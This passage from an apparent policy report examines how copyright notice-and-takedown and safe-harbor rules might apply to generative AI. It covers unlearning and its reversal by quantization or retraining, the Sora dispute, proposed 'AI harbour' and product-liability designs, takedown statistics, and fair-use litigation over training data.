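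Companies would have little reason to offer this voluntarily. The technology news site Techdirt has pointed out that a platform faces almost no legal cost for wrongly removing material, but could have to pay a great deal for leaving infringing material up. The imbalance could be worse with AI, because someone who uploads a video will probably notice if it is removed, while a chatbot user may never learn what the chatbot would have written.

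The rule on closing repeat infringers' accounts would also need rethinking. Some chatbots don't require an account, so the deployer has none to close. Users who do have accounts may get a copied page without asking for one, and it would be odd to ban them for it.

### Unlearning and retraining

Unlearning is meant to address the cause by changing the model's weights. A developer typically assembles a forget set, here the novel, and a retain set of material the model should keep. In one common method, the developer then trains the model in reverse on the forget set, so that the novel's actual next words become less likely. In some versions, the developer also trains the model normally on the retain set to limit the damage.

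One difficulty is that compressing a model, which companies often do to make it cheaper to run, can undo unlearning. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, and four bits allow only 16 possible values. Unlearning usually changes the weights very slightly, so they can round to the same values they would have had without it. *QUAIL* (2026) found that after 4-bit rounding, more than 99.9 percent of the values were the same with and without unlearning.

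*DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) tested seven unlearning methods on a Llama model with eight billion weights. Models that passed a check at 16-bit precision again produced content they were supposed to have forgotten when compressed to 4 bits, but compression to 8 bits did not bring it back. No method achieved all three of strong forgetting, a useful model and resistance to compression. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026), which tests unlearning on the Harry Potter books and BBC News articles, also focuses on 4-bit compression because 8-bit results stay close to those of the uncompressed model.

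Further training can also undo unlearning. In one experiment in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), unlearning cut a model's score on the target material from 78.90 to 0, and retraining it on such material raised the score to 78.21. In the same experiment, compression alone did not bring the material back. The problem is more serious for models with published weights, because anyone who has the weights can train them further.

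Another approach leaves the weights unchanged and suppresses the content while the model runs. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) tested this on three sizes of Llama model, mostly with text about invented authors. With 4-bit compression, the two smaller models stayed within 0.01 of the best usefulness score in each test, while the main methods that change weights lost either usefulness or some of their ability to suppress the text. This approach could suit a chatbot company, which runs the model itself, but anyone who downloaded the weights could run the model without the suppression.

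The most reliable option is to train a new model without the book, but Lee and colleagues called doing this for each new notice "completely unworkable" because of the time and expense. The developer would also have to find other copies of the text in the training data. Wei and colleagues noted that a company can license a large collection of posts from a site like Reddit without knowing whether any of them contain infringing material.

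A more realistic duty might be to filter the novel's text out of the current model's output and leave the novel out of the next model's training data. Developers train new models regularly, so they could collect notices and act on them together at the next training run. Until then, the novelist would depend on an imperfect filter.

### What happened with Sora

OpenAI tried a version of notice and takedown when it launched its Sora video app on September 30, 2025. It told studios and talent agencies that it would block particular characters at their request and respond to complaints about videos, but would not accept an opt-out covering all of an owner's works. Users quickly posted many videos of well-known cartoon and video game characters.

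On October 3, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that owners would get more detailed control over their characters, closer to the opt-in system the app already used for real people's faces. Charles Rivkin, the head of the Motion Picture Association, replied on October 6 that preventing infringement was OpenAI's responsibility, not the owners'. The app also began refusing many more requests for famous characters.

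OpenAI had offered copyright owners more than Section 512 requires of a host, because it was willing to block a character as well as delete individual videos. The studios still objected that OpenAI would act only after they asked, even though its own product was generating the videos. They had lost a similar argument against YouTube, but in that case users had supplied the clips.

### Three designs for a new regime

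Courts could create a notice-and-takedown system for AI without new legislation. Lee and colleagues described three ways to do this. Courts could treat users as the direct infringers and hold the AI company secondarily liable only if it ignored specific infringements. They could accept the company's fair use defense only if it took reasonable precautions, including responding to notices. Or they could find the company liable but order it to act only against infringements it knew about.

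Cox has largely ruled out the first of these, because knowledge alone no longer makes a company liable for what its users do. The other two still seem possible, since both can apply when the company itself makes the copy.

Lee and colleagues expected such a system to resemble Section 512, even though the statute mostly doesn't apply. Judges have two decades of cases on what a responsible online company does, and they would probably look for the same things here: a channel for notices, prompt blocking, a business model that doesn't depend on infringement, and a policy for repeat infringers.

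A court can tailor an injunction. Shutting down a whole model would prevent a great deal of lawful speech, so the court might instead order the company to stop infringing outputs and let it choose the method. A company that disobeys can face escalating fines. However, the judge would be ordering the company to do something that nobody knows how to do perfectly.

For published weights, courts would have to choose between two rules. They could excuse the developer because the model has many lawful uses, as the Supreme Court excused Sony over the Betamax. Or they could hold that a developer who put protected works into a model can't use the difficulty of removing them as a defense. Lee and colleagues thought that under the second rule, some companies would train on unlicensed works but keep their models behind guarded services, while open models would mostly have to rely on public-domain and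 openly licensed works.

Lin and Guan (2025), in *From safe harbours to AI harbours*, would have Congress write a new safe harbor for outputs. They argue that Section 512 fits badly because several companies share responsibility for an output, AI providers help to create it, and there is often no stable file for an owner to find and report. Their "AI harbour" would give each company its own conditions for immunity:

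- Data suppliers would disclose where their material came from.
- Developers would curate their datasets, reduce memorization and watermark outputs.
- Deployers would filter outputs, handle complaints and adopt policies on repeat infringers.

The novelist would complain to the deployer, which would have to run a filter. The supplier's records could help her find out how the book got into the dataset. If she came across the page on someone's website instead, she might be able to identify the service that generated it from a watermark.

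A new AI Division in the Copyright Office would certify companies, audit them and endorse technical standards that it developed with the industry. Under Section 512, by contrast, a host usually learns whether it qualifies only when someone sues. Certification would give companies more certainty, but the audits would have to be thorough. Khan and Sohel's results suggest that an auditor who tested only the full-size model could certify a model that reproduces the novel once the deployer compresses the model. Lin and Guan recognize that critics may question whether the plan is administratively feasible and how it would interact with fair use.

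A different approach borrows from product liability, the law on defective goods. The legal scholars Peter Menell and David Nimmer proposed it for secondary copyright liability before generative AI existed. A court would ask whether the company could have used a safer design, and whether that design would have reduced harm enough to outweigh any loss of usefulness. For an AI service, the court could consider policies as well as software, including whether the company tested its model for copying and acted against repeat infringers. The novelist might win by showing that a rival's affordable filter would have blocked the page without making the chatbot much less useful.

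Unlike a safe harbor, this test would make the lack of a feasible safeguard a ground for holding the company responsible for its users' infringement. It would keep up with technology better than a list of conditions written in 1998. But a company couldn't be sure in advance that it had done enough, and it might hesitate to invent a better filter if courts would then expect everyone to use it. Copyright owners would also struggle to prove what was feasible because developers keep so much of their work secret.

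After Cox, courts probably can't adopt the test for contributory infringement, because a careless design neither induces infringement nor tailors a service to it. At most, a missing filter might support other evidence of intent, as it did against Grokster. Congress could still enact the test and protect companies with reasonable safeguards from vicarious liability. Under current law, a company that keeps control over its model to prevent copying also gives copyright owners evidence for a vicarious claim, and this protection would remove that disincentive.

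## Arguments for and against a safe harbor for model developers

Congress could protect AI developers in two ways. A safe harbor for outputs would limit what a company owes when its model produces a close copy, as long as the company responds to notices and takes other precautions. A safe harbor for training would limit what the company owes for copying works to build the model. A safe harbor for outputs is easier to justify, because a company can at least try to block an output once someone complains.

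No bill in Congress appears to offer AI developers immunity from copyright claims. The best-known copyright bills would make developers disclose more. The U.S. Senate's *CLEAR Act* (2026) would require them to tell the head of the Copyright Office which copyrighted works they used to build a model. *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) also lists the TRAIN Act, which would let copyright owners subpoena a developer's training records.

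### Certainty for developers

AI companies have to build and sell models while courts are still deciding their copyright liability. In *To Preserve US AI Leadership, Congress Must Address Copyright*, Levine (2025) counted at least 39 active lawsuits over training and warned that the lawsuits threatened the US lead in AI.

In Bartz v. Anthropic, authors sued Anthropic over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to settle for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 480,000 books. Statutory damages for that many works could range from about $360 million, which is more than most startups could have paid, to $72 billion.

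Section 512 eased a similar fear for websites. For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Urban, Karaganis and Schofield surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen online services and senders of takedown notices. The services considered the safe harbor fundamental to their freedom to operate, and even the copyright owners, who had many complaints, called the system central to their enforcement work.

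But a safe harbor only helps companies that can afford its conditions. Most of the services in the study received few notices and had people review them. Some worried that large numbers of automated notices would force them to buy expensive systems, or that the filters used by some larger platforms would become standard. An AI company might need a filter from its first day, because it has no uploaded file to delete. Only a large developer can spread that cost over millions of users. Congress could ask less of small companies, or a startup could rent a filter along with its model, though the startup would then depend on a larger competitor.

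Court rulings may also provide some of the certainty that developers want. Cox already protects them from most contributory claims. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup held in Bartz that training a model on the plaintiffs' books was fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in Kadrey, largely because the plaintiffs had offered little evidence of harm to their market.

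Neither ruling binds other courts, and Giella reported in November 2026 that the question was still unsettled. Developers can therefore be more certain about infringement by their users than about their own.

### Who should look for copies

Stanton reasoned in his 2013 ruling for YouTube that Congress had left finding infringement to copyright owners. The same reasoning has some force for AI outputs. A novelist can recognize a page of her own book and knows whom she has allowed to use it, but a chatbot company may not know whose page it is or who has permission to use it. Midjourney makes a version of this argument in its defense.

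However, Lee and colleagues stressed that a developer chooses its own training data, unlike YouTube, whose users chose its videos. Copyright owners often can't see that data, and they can't see most outputs because these appear in private chats. The CLEAR and TRAIN Acts would give owners more information about the data, but outputs would still be hard to find.

Artists' advocates have objected before to shielding companies from liability for what their own systems do. The Trichordist's *The AI Safe Harbor is an Unconstitutional Violation of State Protections* opposed a proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation. That "safe harbor" did not involve copyright immunity, but the post cited a federal appeals court ruling that TikTok's recommendations were its own expressive activity, so a law protecting platforms from liability for other people's posts did not cover them. An artist could argue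 that a model's output is even more clearly the company's own.

Even on ordinary websites, where copyright owners can search for copies, many describe a game of "whack-a-mole" in which the same material reappears after each takedown. The U.S. Copyright Office reported this complaint in *Section 512 of Title 17* (2020), which drew on tens of thousands of written responses, nine empirical studies and roundtables in three cities.

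The Copyright Office concluded that the balance Congress intended had been "tilted askew". It questioned how courts read the knowledge rules and whether copyright owners should have to supply a separate web address for every infringing copy.

The volume has grown since then. Van der Sar's *Google's Frozen DMCA Report Misses 3.4 Billion URLs, Raw Data Shows* found that takedown notices to Google Search had listed 21.3 billion web addresses by November 28, 2026, including 5.25 billion that year. About 250 million of the 2026 reports concerned three domains of Anna's Archive, a pirate library. Google removed at least 90 percent of those links, but a pirate site can move to a new domain, and senders then have to file new notices.

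These counts overstate the human effort, since one company was sending 10 million links a day for book publishers in September, too many to type by hand. More than half of the addresses reported in November weren't in Google's search index.

Online services dispute the Copyright Office's diagnosis. Many told the Office that Section 512 had succeeded because it let them grow without crippling lawsuits. The Office itself acknowledged that authors had gained new tools and audiences, and that the public could lawfully get more works than ever.

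A heavy burden on copyright owners also doesn't prove that the balance has shifted if, as Judge Stanton held, Congress deliberately put that burden on them. The Copyright Office admitted that much of the data on takedowns is privately held, and it did not recommend any wholesale changes.

An AI safe harbor might require fewer notices than the DMCA does. If one notice added a whole book to a company's output filter, a novelist wouldn't have to report each copy separately. But she would still have to contact every company that runs a chatbot.

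### Removing lawful speech

Users have the opposite complaint, that services take down lawful material. To test this, Urban and colleagues had a team of law graduates and researchers read a random sample of 108 million takedown requests, mostly to Google's web search, covering six months in 2013.

Nearly 30 percent of the requests were of questionable validity. In about 4 percent, the material did not match the work it supposedly infringed, which would mean about 4.5 million mistaken requests in the full set. About 7 percent targeted material that might have been fair use. In a separate sample from Google's image search, 70 percent of the requests raised serious questions, but one person had sent more than half of that sample.

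Google helped fund the study, but the researchers disclosed this and said no funder had directed or reviewed their work. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* pointed out that the researchers had read 1,826 web search requests, not 108 million as some news reports implied. It also criticized them for grouping clerical errors with abuse. A post on a University of Akron blog argued that data from one search engine could not justify changes to the whole system.

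These objections are good reasons not to treat the 30 percent figure as the share of lawful material removed, since a badly written request can still concern a pirated film. The 4 percent figure is harder to dismiss, because a notice that names the wrong work is mistaken.

YouTube has published newer figures for Content ID, its automated matching system. According to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, claims rose 14 percent that year. Uploaders disputed 12.8 million of them, or 0.51 percent, and won 67 percent of the disputes, or about 8.7 million. Some of those claims may have been valid, since an uploader also wins if the claimant doesn't respond in time.

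A low dispute rate could mean that nearly all the claims are correct. When YouTube made a similar argument about earlier figures, the digital rights group EFF rejected it, saying that creators are afraid to dispute claims because they might lose their channels. Both explanations are probably partly true, and the figures don't measure how many people gave up on a dispute they would have won.

Only owners approved by YouTube can use Content ID, and 4,454 of them made more than 99 percent of all copyright claims on the site in 2025. Nearly 300,000 other owners used an ordinary web form. YouTube's reviewers thought more than 6 percent of the requests through the form were probably false claims of ownership.

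IBTimes UK's *AI Music Company Running 500 YouTube Channels Gets a Real Musician's Original* (2026) describes a disputed removal. YouTube took down Samantha Shokin's recording of "Bre Petrunko", a Bulgarian folk song in the public domain, after a claim by Media Nov Records, which later withdrew the claim.

### What immunity would buy

Supporters of a conditional safe harbor, such as the proposed "AI harbour", see it as a trade in which developers adopt safeguards in return for protection from damages.

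Section 512 is weak evidence that such a trade works, because it requires little of hosts and doesn't make them monitor their sites. *Between Copyright and Computer Science* (2024) notes that YouTube built Content ID instead of relying on the law alone. YouTube launched the system in 2007, a few months after Viacom sued. eBay built a program for reporting counterfeit goods even though trademark law has no equivalent of Section 512. Fear of a lawsuit, or a wish to keep business partners, can evidently lead companies to build safeguards too.

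Congress also has less to offer developers since *Cox*. A company won't accept expensive conditions for protection from contributory claims it already expects to defeat, but it might accept them for protection from direct infringement claims over outputs, which it could still lose.

The International Center for Law & Economics uses an example from the economics of pollution to caution against absolute rules on either side. If a factory has an unlimited right to pollute and bargaining with the neighbors is too costly, the factory has no reason to cut its pollution, even when doing so would be cheap. If the neighbors have an absolute right to clean air, they have no reason to reduce the harm themselves, even when that would be cheaper.

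By the same logic, developers would have little reason to prevent copying if they were fully immune, and copyright owners would have little reason to help prevent it if developers were automatically liable. ICLE suggests that new property rights might help the two sides bargain.

YouTube shows that copyright owners and platforms can make deals alongside a safe harbor. Owners chose to earn money from more than 90 percent of their Content ID claims in 2025, usually leaving the video up, and by the end of 2024 YouTube had paid them more than $12 billion in advertising revenue through the system. Dividing the money from a chatbot would be harder because YouTube can link an advertisement to a particular video, while a chatbot's answer may draw on thousands of works and carry no advertisement.

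### Training is harder to fit

When a website deletes a pirated film, nobody can watch that copy there anymore. Training has no equivalent remedy, because by the time an owner complains, the developer has already copied the work and built the model. Unlearning is unreliable and retraining is expensive, so a notice might only keep the work out of the next model, and the developer could go on earning money from the current one.

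Defenders of training answer that there is nothing to undo, because training is fair use. The Justice Department took their side in a statement in the New York Times's case against OpenAI. *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* (Albanese, 2026) reports that the department argued mandatory "paid licensing" would put American AI companies at a disadvantage against foreign competitors. The department also warned that a ruling against OpenAI could threaten national security and hurt smaller publishers, *Justice Department backs OpenAI in copyright fight with The New York Times* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports.

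Techdirt's *The DOJ's AI Fair Use Brief Is Correct* (2026) agreed with the Justice Department about fair use but argued that the department had no credibility. EFF filed its own brief in the litigation on October 30, before the court had ruled on fair use. In *Rewriting Copyright Law for Generative AI Would Hurt Everyone*, McSherry and Noble (2026) wrote that EFF was defending the public's interest, because a narrower fair use doctrine would also affect researchers, artists, journalists and people with disabilities. ICLE, however, thought it unclear that training, as OpenAI described it, should qualify as fair use.

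If training is fair use, developers don't need a safe harbor for it. If it isn't, a safe harbor would deprive copyright owners of a legal claim that may be worth a great deal. It would also weaken their position in licensing negotiations, since few developers would pay for a license if they could copy for free until someone objected. The Copyright Alliance (2025), which represents creators and copyright owners, told the government that policy should not make their rights "subservient to the interests of AI companies" and pointed to a growing market for AI licenses.

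A safe harbor for training would replace or join some of these rules:

| Rule | Who must act | When | Who is paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case fair use | The owner sues, and the developer has to justify the copying | After copying | Owners who win or settle |
| Opt-out | The owner reserves the rights | Before copying | Nobody, unless an owner opts out and then sells a license |
| Licensing | The developer gets permission | Before copying | The rights holder, who may not be the author |
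| EU duties on model providers | The developer adopts a copyright policy and publishes a summary of its training data | When it offers the model in the EU | Nobody, under these duties alone |

A safe harbor based on notices would most closely resemble an opt-out, except that owners could object only after their works had been copied. Under the EU's opt-out rule, companies may copy works for text and data mining (analysis by computer) if they have lawful access to them and the owner has not reserved the rights. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and respecting these reservations.

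An opt-out still leaves copyright owners with much of the work of protecting their material. A photographer can put a notice on her own website, but she may not control the other sites that carry her pictures. The UK government proposed an opt-out in December 2024 and dropped it as its preferred option after strong objections from artists.

An opt-out rule also doesn't settle what happens if a model memorizes a work. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German music rights society, over the lyrics of nine songs. The court held that the memorized lyrics were copies inside the model and that the EU's exception for text and data mining did not cover them. It also held OpenAI, not the user, responsible when ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics. GEMA has since won a ruling against the music generator Suno. An American safe harbor would not protect developers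 from such claims in Germany, so a company selling the same model in both countries would still have to satisfy German copyright owners.
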